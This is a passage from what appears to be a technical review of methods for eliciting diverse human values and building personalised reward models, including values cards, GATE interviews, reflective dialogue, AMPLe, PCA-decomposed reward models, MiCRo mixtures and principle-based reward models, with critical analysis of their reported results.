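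A short list is also easy to inspect and dispute. Anyone can read HelpSteer2's five attributes and notice that formatting is absent, but finding the same gap in a reward model trained only on comparisons takes an experiment. Published weights would also let a group object that a developer undervalues something important to them. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly argue that people should be able to trace a model's behaviour back to the values behind it, though they consider short lists of general principles too vague for this.

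Every usable model also has to simplify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A complete record of someone's comparisons would take up far more space and give little guidance in a new situation. A list of values is therefore adequate in practice if its omissions don't change the decisions it informs.

A longer list is a good way to fix an omission if somebody has identified the missing value and can pay for the labels. It also reduces ambiguity, since a developer can replace "honesty" with three narrower attributes, although annotators may still interpret those differently. It does not help with values that cannot be traded off at a fixed rate, because each new attribute also needs a weight. Those values require a different rule for combining the scores. A longer list also does not make preferences stable, and reading 20 attributes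 might even give annotators concerns they did not have before.

### Turning slogans into criteria

Klingefjord and colleagues tested an alternative to a fixed list, in which people supply their own terms. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, including the one about abortion and one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked what an AI system should consider when answering that question.

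If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves, or about someone they admired, and what had mattered in those choices. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which participants could edit. Even people who started with a statement such as "Abortion is murder" could usually end up with a card, and 97% of participants did. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values from only three questions.

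Participants then read short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values people considered wiser in which context. When participants saw where their own value was on the map, 89% agreed that the position was fair. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway the result.

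One result is in tension with the claim that values are highly specific to their context. When participants selected the values they thought wise to apply to their chosen question, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, which also supports the case for a shared list. However, the software had picked cards similar to each participant's own, so the result does not show that any card would transfer equally well.

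The study measured whether people recognised and endorsed their values. It did not train a reward model on the cards or test whether the cards predict which answers people choose.

### GATE: five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did test predictions in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 asks a person questions for five minutes and then uses the transcript to predict that person's later judgments. They divided 388 participants between three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

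GPT-4 asked participants open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for them to judge. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. When the subject was articles, two more groups labelled existing examples. The software selected these at random for one group and from 15 clusters for the other.

In one conversation, GPT-4 asked whether it was ethical to steal bread if the thief could afford it but the shop was closed. The participant said no, because breaking in would damage the shop. A designer listing attributes in advance might include hunger, poverty and the size of the company but not damage to the building. Follow-up questions can also clarify an ambiguous answer. For example, someone who says they like tennis articles may want to follow tournaments or improve their own serve.

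GATE generally predicted participants' judgments better than GPT-4 did with no information about the participants, although for email addresses only asking about borderline cases improved predictions significantly. It did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of final predictions, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers also considered how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, but not significantly on stealing bread. For articles, open-ended questions worked significantly better than labelling examples.

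Participants generally rated GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, on a seven-point scale. Yes-or-no questions and borderline cases were particularly easy. Some of the paragraphs participants wrote were misleading. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Kirk and colleagues' survey had found a similar gap between the attributes people called important and the answers they chose. Specific cases can reveal such gaps, which may explain why only the borderline cases helped significantly with email addresses.

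Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had influenced people's later judgments. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had talked to GPT-4 with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and found no systematic difference. The conversations are therefore unlikely to have pushed answers strongly in one direction. But because the two groups contained different people, the conversations could still have changed some answers to "yes" and others to "no", with the changes cancelling out.

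### Reflective dialogue: a reward model for each person

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a separate reward model for each person, using GPT-3.5 both to conduct the interview and to score behaviour afterwards. Their method has four steps:

1. The software groups examples of an AI agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person one from each group. The person says whether it fits a value, such as respect, and why.
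2. The language model suggests which features the person seems to be using and proposes others. The person accepts or rejects them, and can go back and revise the earlier answers.
3. The model estimates the probability p that a new example fits the person's idea of respect. It asks about the example with the highest uncertainty, 1 − |p − (1 − p)|. This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the model is certain.
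4. The full conversation becomes part of the model's prompt whenever it judges new behaviour.

The researchers tested the method with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully while collecting apples in a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. In the second, the other nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 situations, and the researchers used these labels to train and test the models.

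The researchers mainly compared their method with a language model that had people's explanations of examples but not the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on each person's labels, and on everyone's labels together. The table shows how often each method matched a person's judgments. The farming figures weight respectful and disrespectful behaviour equally, so guessing would score 50%.

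| Method | Farming (21 people) | Car accidents (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the language model's accuracy in both studies, by 9 and 12 percentage points. Blair and colleagues attribute the improvement to reflection, but the dialogue also gave the model more information about each person. Comparing it with an equally long conversation that did not encourage reflection could separate the two explanations.

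The farming study provides evidence that one word can cover several standards. Participants used 12 features between them to judge respect. One considered only whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, three used seven features each, and only two used the same set. Most combined features through ranked or conditional rules, which a simple weighted sum does not directly represent. Agreement on the labels was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34.

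Sharing data helps when people largely agree. In the car study, agreement was higher, at 0.46, and ordinary labels worked better than the dialogue. A second type of network, which processed images of the accidents, also did better with everyone's labels (77%) than with one person's (67%).

Blair and colleagues say their method needs fewer examples, since the dialogues used only four in the farming study and six in the car study, but it did not save time. Participants spent an average of 16 minutes on the farming dialogue and 18 on the car dialogue. They labelled 50 situations in less time, about 14 minutes for farming and 12 for cars. At that pace, 30 labels take about eight minutes for farming and seven for cars. For cars, labelling therefore produced a better model in less than half the time. For farming, the dialogue took about twice as long as labelling, but its model scored nine points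 higher. The researchers did not test whether another eight minutes of labelling would have closed that gap.

Several participants changed their definition of respect after the language model suggested other features. The theory of constructed preferences would predict this, but such changes make the results harder to interpret because a participant may have discovered something they already cared about or adopted a suggestion that seemed reasonable at the time. Other participants could not fully explain their choices. One participant in the car study relied on "vibes" for several difficult cases, and an interview can record that explanation but can't turn it into a rule.

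### AMPLe: weights without new attributes

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, agree that people find it hard to articulate their preferences, but still keep the attribute list. Their method, AMPLe, assumes that scores for qualities such as helpfulness and humour are the same for everyone, and uses a series of comparisons to estimate the weight one person gives each quality. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

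With two attributes, the only unknown is the weight on humour, and AMPLe begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It first asks the person to compare two answers, one a point funnier and the other a point more helpful. Someone who picks the funnier answer probably gives humour a weight above 0.5, so AMPLe multiplies the probability of weights above 0.5 by, say, 0.9 and the probability of lower weights by 0.1. The lower weights keep some probability in case the person clicked the wrong answer by mistake.

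It then looks for the comparison that splits the remaining probability in half, as in twenty questions. The halfway point is now a weight of 0.72 on humour. In a suitable pair, one answer is a point funnier and the other is 2.6 points more helpful, because someone with that weight would find them equally good (0.72 × 1 ≈ 0.28 × 2.6).

Each question is easy to answer, and the answers give weights that a multi-attribute reward model can use directly. But the method assumes much of what the critics dispute, namely a complete list, shared meanings, fixed trade-offs and stable weights. It also cannot represent someone who dislikes humour. The researchers used simulated users who followed the same weighted-sum formula, so their experiments could not show whether real people violate those assumptions. Similar work still uses predefined attributes. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language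 Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), for example, compares ways of selecting response pairs using scores on five dimensions.

Interviews with a few dozen members of a group could show which attributes to list, and AMPLe could then estimate each person's weights from a handful of comparisons.

### Stability over time and across populations

GATE and the reflective dialogue predicted judgments that people made in the same session as the interview. Neither study shows whether participants would have given the same answers a month later. Their later choices should still match the transcript if the interview helped them discover lasting values, but match it less well if it produced a temporary opinion. To test this, researchers would have to invite participants back, have them judge some of the same cases again, and compare the results with those of people who had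 only labelled examples.

The samples are weak evidence about larger populations. Blair and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 39 years old and from one university, Li and colleagues' were English speakers, and Klingefjord and colleagues' were all American. Covering more groups would be expensive. Interviewing 385 people in each of 32 groups, at 15 minutes per person and $15 an hour, would cost about $46,000, compared with $2,700 for the single comparison priced earlier.

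Answers in people's own words are also hard to count. To report that 40% of a group value informed consent, researchers have to decide which descriptions refer to the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues did this when they merged duplicates into 85 values. The result is again a list, but it came from participants and links values to contexts.

Simulated interviews would be cheaper, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people's answers well only for articles and email addresses. It failed on the question of stealing bread, where people's values mattered most. Ding and colleagues add that simulations are more accurate for some individuals than for others, so using them instead of interviews could misrepresent the people whose values the original list left out.

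## Experiments that find the attributes in comparisons or written comments

Developers already have millions of pairwise comparisons and a smaller number of written comments. Several research teams have searched this material for attributes instead of fixing a list or interviewing people. An algorithm can find a learned dimension in comparisons, meaning a direction of preference that nobody named beforehand. Written comments contain attributes in the annotators' own words.

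### Principal component analysis of response differences

Luo and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model. Just before its final layer, the model represents a response as a row of numbers called an embedding, with 2,048 numbers in the smaller model they used and 4,096 in the larger one. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is r = w · φ, where φ is the embedding and w is the row of weights. A different w gives the same response a different reward, so each w can represent a different taste.

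Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, finds and combines such rows of weights in four steps:

1. Run the reward model on a large set of comparisons and record the embeddings. Luo and colleagues used 550,000 comparisons, a mixture of human and GPT labels.
2. For each comparison, subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. Call the difference z.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a w and gives a reward of its own. PCA leaves the sign open, so a direction that tracks length could reward either long or short answers, and a developer has to consider both.
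4. Collect a few comparisons from a new user and compute the average penalty L_i of each direction on them. Direction i gets the weight k_i = e^(−L_i) / Σ_j e^(−L_j), and the user's reward is the weighted sum.

Suppose a user picks the short necklace answer. One direction scores that answer one point higher than the long one, and the reversed direction scores it one point lower. Their penalties are 0.31 and 1.31, so if these are the only two directions, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

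PCA can find a taste that cancels out in pooled training. In the evenly split necklace population, the differences in length average zero but vary widely, and PCA detects that variation.

PCA would find the same directions if the annotators had chosen at random. It works from the average of the products zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping the two responses turns z into −z, which leaves every product unchanged. The annotators' choices could affect the result only through the average difference, which Luo and colleagues assume to be zero. The directions therefore describe how responses differ, whether or not people disagree about those differences. Information about preferences has to come from the reward model that produced the embeddings and from the new user's comparisons.

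Luo and colleagues also argue mathematically for PCA, using an approximation under which the best w is one of PCA's directions. They do not work out the value of a constant in the argument, which is −1/4, and with a negative constant the only solution to their equation is w = 0. They call the relationship approximate themselves, so the support for the method comes from its test results.

The table shows the smaller reward model's accuracy, in percent, on five categories of RPR, the dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of responses to suit opposing criteria.

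| Category | Single reward model | Best of 100 PCA directions | 100 random directions, reweighted | 100 PCA directions, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 87.1 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Humour | 69.0 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 97.5 |
| Average | 71.4 | – | 84.8 | 90.0 |

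For the best-directions column, the researchers tried 100 directions on the test pairs and reported the highest score in each category. This inflates the results, because with about 85 pairs per category, the best of 100 independent sets of random guesses would score about 64%. Luck could therefore account for almost half of the rise from 50.6% to 79.8% on user-friendliness, but not for the 96.4% on humour.

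The reweighted columns avoid this problem, because five labelled pairs from each category set the weights. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 different draws of five pairs. However, random directions account for about 70% of the improvement over the single reward model. Much of the gain thus came from having many directions and five labelled examples for choosing among them, which the single model lacked. PCA scored about five points higher than the better set of random directions, and did so with the larger reward model too.

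The gains were smaller on RewardBench, where the method raised the smaller model's accuracy from 73.3% to 81.4% and the larger one's from 87.1% to 88.5%. The results became unstable with three labelled examples instead of five or more.

### A mixture of reward models

Shen and colleagues proved that a single reward model has an irreducible error when groups differ, and their method, MiCRo, is a proposed remedy. It trains several small reward models, called heads, on top of one shared model that stays fixed. A router, which is a small neural network, reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight π_k(x). The predicted probability is

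P(a preferred to b | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b))

ArmoRM, the multi-attribute reward model with 19 scores, also weights its scores according to the prompt. But its developers specified which attribute each score measures, whereas MiCRo's heads have no assigned meaning. MiCRo's training loss includes an extra term that penalizes the router for relying on a single head.

The heads sometimes cannot learn anything from anonymous comparisons. If two groups are equally large and have exactly opposite tastes, the mixture predicts 0.5 · σ(g) + 0.5 · σ(−g) = 0.5 whatever the gap g is, so heads with the correct gap of 2.2 fit the necklace choices no better than heads with a gap of zero. If instead 80% of people like short answers, the share choosing the short one cannot exceed 80%, however much longer the other answer is, and this ceiling is evidence of a second group. Differences between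 prompts also help, for example if people want brevity about jewellery and detail about tenancy law.

In a second stage, Shen and colleagues also give the router a stated criterion and train it on 50 labelled comparisons per attribute. For each comparison, they multiply each head's weight by e^(−L/τ), where L is the head's penalty, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. The router learns to reproduce these new weights. If two heads start with equal weights and give the chosen response probabilities of 90% and 10%, their new weights at τ = 1 are 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers set τ to 0.001 or less, which gives nearly all the weight to whichever head did best on that comparison.

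| Average accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 3B | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Mixture with the same weights for every prompt, 3B | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| MiCRo, 3B | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 71.1 | 84.0 |
| Best MiCRo head for each attribute, chosen on the test set | 81.1 | 92.1 |

ArmoRM used over 500,000 attribute labels and a larger base model, yet MiCRo came close to it on RPR and beat it by seven points on HelpSteer2. MiCRo had the advantage of training on other parts of the same two datasets. On HelpSteer2, a single reward model with that advantage also beat ArmoRM by five points, so the mixture contributed only about two. The last row again shows how much choosing on the test set can inflate a method's score. On RPR, the best heads averaged 92.1%, but a router choosing between them after 50 examples per attribute reached 82.2%.

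The training comparisons also came from attribute labels. For each attribute, Shen and colleagues chose the higher-rated response as the winner. They left out ties and pairs on which all the attributes agreed, then mixed the remaining comparisons without the attributes' names. A long, inaccurate answer could therefore beat another answer on verbosity and lose to the same answer on correctness. All 23,500 HelpSteer2 comparisons depended on the fine-grained ratings that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment shows that a mixture can partly recover removed attribute names, but people who make one overall choice between two answers do not record a separate verdict for each attribute.

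Shen and colleagues also trained MiCRo on preference-700K, a collection of comparisons from eight public datasets, and tested it on RPR. This setup is closer to how a developer would use the method. MiCRo's average accuracy was about 81%, compared with 80% for a single reward model, a difference of roughly seven of the 699 test pairs.

### Tests drawn from the same lists

Both teams test their methods on predefined attributes (the five from HelpSteer2 and up to nine categories from RPR), although they present the methods as a way past such attributes. None of the test categories covers, for example, whether a chatbot keeps a promise it made earlier in the conversation, so a method that learned to track this would score no higher for it. The examples that set the weights also come from the same lists as the test pairs. High scores are therefore evidence that a developer who knows which attributes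 matter can find them in existing data with few new labels, which would save money. The tests don't measure whether the methods capture anything people value outside the lists.

Neither team ran the earlier check for missing attributes, which uses pairs that tie on every listed attribute and would be a better test. A researcher could fit weights to some of a person's choices, then predict that person's choices on tied pairs. If the learned dimensions predicted 60% of those choices correctly and random directions 50%, the learned dimensions would capture something the list lacks. The Community Alignment Dataset has enough comparisons per person to try this, although the researcher would first have to score its responses on the listed attributes.

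The embedding also limits what the methods can find. If a reward model represents two responses identically, no set of weights can score them differently. All 2,048 PCA directions together can express any preference that is linear in the embedding, but fitting that many weights takes a lot of data. Keeping only the first 100 reduces the data needed but discards the directions in which responses vary least. A quality that matters in only a few conversations, such as informed consent in medical advice, could easily be lost with them.

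### Response times as a second signal

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tests its method on real people's choices, though only choices of snacks. The method uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from some of their earlier ones, without any retraining. The paper claims that choices alone are not enough to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of person, even with unlimited data, and proposes adding the time each choice took.

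The claim is too broad because the proof covers only a simplified transformer that must convert everyone's choices into preference weights with one fixed linear formula. No such formula works for everyone, because the relationship between weights and choices is nonlinear. But under the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights from enough varied comparisons.

Response times make the relationship linear. The paper assumes that a person accumulates evidence at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Decisions are then faster when the gap is large, and

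reward gap = (share choosing a − share choosing b) / (2 × average response time)

For the first necklace group, the difference in shares is 0.8 and the average time is 0.18 in the model's units, which gives 2.2. Someone with no preference would take 0.25. If people decide faster when they care more, response times could also help measure how strongly they feel, which choice frequencies do not always show.

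In the snack study, 42 participants chose between two pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one item at random from the pair they picked. Given 16 earlier choices by a person left out of its training, the transformer predicted that person's later choices with 63.1% accuracy, or 70.5% when it also had response times. Given four choices, its accuracy was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them. In a simulation with the simplified transformer, response times raised accuracy for new types of people from 78.3% to 89.1% but lowered it for familiar types from 93.6% to 87.8%.

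Participants in the snack study had rated every food beforehand, and the model received those ratings, so it did not have to infer what people liked about the food. Choices between chatbot answers would also be harder to time, because a developer would have to separate reading time from decision time. A 356-word answer takes more than a minute to read, however strongly the reader feels about it. The paper acknowledges that response times may be difficult to collect reliably.

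### Finding out what a learned dimension means

A learned attribute, or direction, is a row of numbers with no name. Luo and colleagues described directions by the test categories on which the directions scored highest, and did not examine them by hand. Such descriptions can mislead because one direction may score well on several categories for the same reason. In the smaller model, the same direction ranked first on both humour and user-friendliness, so it may track an informal tone common to both. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not control what a direction means and that some directions could reward harmful content.

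MiCRo's ten RPR heads are somewhat easier to interpret. One was correct on every clarity pair and 95% of scientific rigour pairs, but on only 33% of creativity pairs and 35% of humour pairs. Another was correct on 90% of creativity pairs and 95% of humour pairs, but on only 28% of clarity pairs and 21% of scientific rigour pairs. Nine of the ten heads resemble one of these two, so the mixture seems to have learned mainly one contrast, between sober and lively answers.

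Shen and colleagues suggest testing each head on safe and harmful responses and switching off any head that scores the harmful ones higher. They also suggest having people read the responses that a head scores highest, which is slower but can reveal a quality that nobody thought to test for.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, studied what existing reward models encode. They kept each model fixed and trained a small classifier on its embeddings to predict human labels for harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. If the classifier succeeds on an attribute, the embeddings contain information about it, although the final layer may not use that information when computing the reward.

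No reward model ranked high on all six attributes. One based on Llama 3.1 reached 90.9% for harmlessness and 72.6% for correctness, while another based on Mistral reached only 67.3% for harmlessness but 74.5% for correctness. Some of the high scores may mean little, because five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if their classifiers always gave the most common label.

Huo and colleagues then measured how far the embedding of a new response lay from clusters of labelled examples for each attribute. When a response was far from every cluster, they could not tell what determined its reward, so they treated the reward as unreliable. When they ignored these rewards while training a language model, its win rate against the starting model rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Ignoring the same number of responses at random gave a win rate of 54.3%.

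The rule may have removed errors, but a response can also be far from all six attributes because people like it for some other quality. Discarding its reward would then remove the kind of preference that learned dimensions are meant to add.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, accepts that learned dimensions are "not inherently interpretable" and instead makes it possible to inspect how people's reward models vote on candidate answers. The method needs comparisons labelled with annotators' identities. It learns the dimensions and each person's weights together, so the dimensions depend on who chose what, unlike PCA directions. Weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another values. An auditor can see how each personal reward model voted and what a different voting rule would have chosen, even without knowing what the dimensions mean.

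To follow changes in values, Freedman keeps the dimensions fixed and fits weights for new people from only a few comparisons. The learned dimensions then act as a fixed set of unnamed attributes, so new weights cannot add a later concern that none of them captures. Freedman demonstrated the method with simulated annotators who had the moral outlooks of different centuries.

### Principles taken from written comments

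With written comments, researchers don't have to work out what to call an attribute, because the annotator who noticed it has already described it. *RLBFF* uses the comments that NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer3, up to three for each response in 40,821 pairs. The language model DeepSeek V3 converted each comment into principles that a response either satisfies or does not. When one annotator praised some corrected code but wanted a note beside the changed line, the model recorded "includes inline comments: no". The attributes vary from response to response, and no one had to list them in advance.

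DeepSeek V3 had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the researchers removed the 2.2% of principles without a plausible quotation. They also dropped every mention of helpfulness, which describes overall quality, and any principle that a response only partly satisfied. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and its answer in 88.9% of cases.

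The researchers then applied a far stricter filter, keeping a principle only if all the other annotators had mentioned a similar one, because a single person's view can be subjective. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging the annotators' different wordings left 33,000. Of these, 1,414 are distinct, far more than HelpSteer2's five attributes, but the most common words are the familiar clarity, accuracy and relevance.

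An annotator who doesn't mention a quality may still agree about it. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of commenting on a response's warmth. At least one will mention it for 66% of responses, but all three will for only 2.7%, so the filter would keep about one in 24 of the responses where anyone mentioned it. For a quality that each annotator mentions 80% of the time, it would keep about half. The filter is more likely to keep qualities that everybody comments on, and would rarely keep a concern specific to a small group.

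The reward model takes a prompt, a response and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is the natural log of the probability of "yes" minus the natural log of the probability of "no", so a 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of about 2.2. A user can supply a different principle at any time.

On PrincipleBench, the test with human labels for specific faults, this model scored 91.6%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data scored 89.5% without reading the principle, a difference of about ten of the 487 samples. Unlike the criteria in RPR, the faults in PrincipleBench are ones nearly everybody dislikes, so a model can do almost as well by judging general quality. The principles helped most with repetition (100% against 89.7%) and clarity (90.6% against 84.4%), while the Bradley–Terry model was slightly better on accuracy.

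The advantage was larger on JudgeBench, which mainly tests correctness. The model with principles scored 76.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 68.9%. The researchers had picked a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 70.9%, so most of the gain depended on knowing which principle to apply. None of these tests compares groups of readers who want different things.

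### Criteria written for each prompt

Other reward models generate criteria for each prompt and grade the responses against them. RLBFF describes two from 2025, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, and notes that users cannot replace the criteria with their own. These criteria require no fixed list of attributes and no human labels for individual attributes, and anyone can read them.

RM-R1 scored 73.9% on PrincipleBench, well below the Bradley–Terry model, but under a stricter rule that required the right answer with the responses in both orders. The *RLBFF* researchers suspect that reward models which reason before judging focus too much on correctness, because their developers start from systems trained on maths and code. A version of the researchers' own model that reasoned first also scored lower, with 83.8% compared with 91.6% for the version that answered immediately.

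If that explanation is right, a model can write a new rubric for every prompt and still overlook the same qualities each time. RubricBench found that judges were more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, which suggests the same weakness. A developer could look for such omissions by comparing the rubrics with annotators' comments on the same responses, including comments that only one person made.
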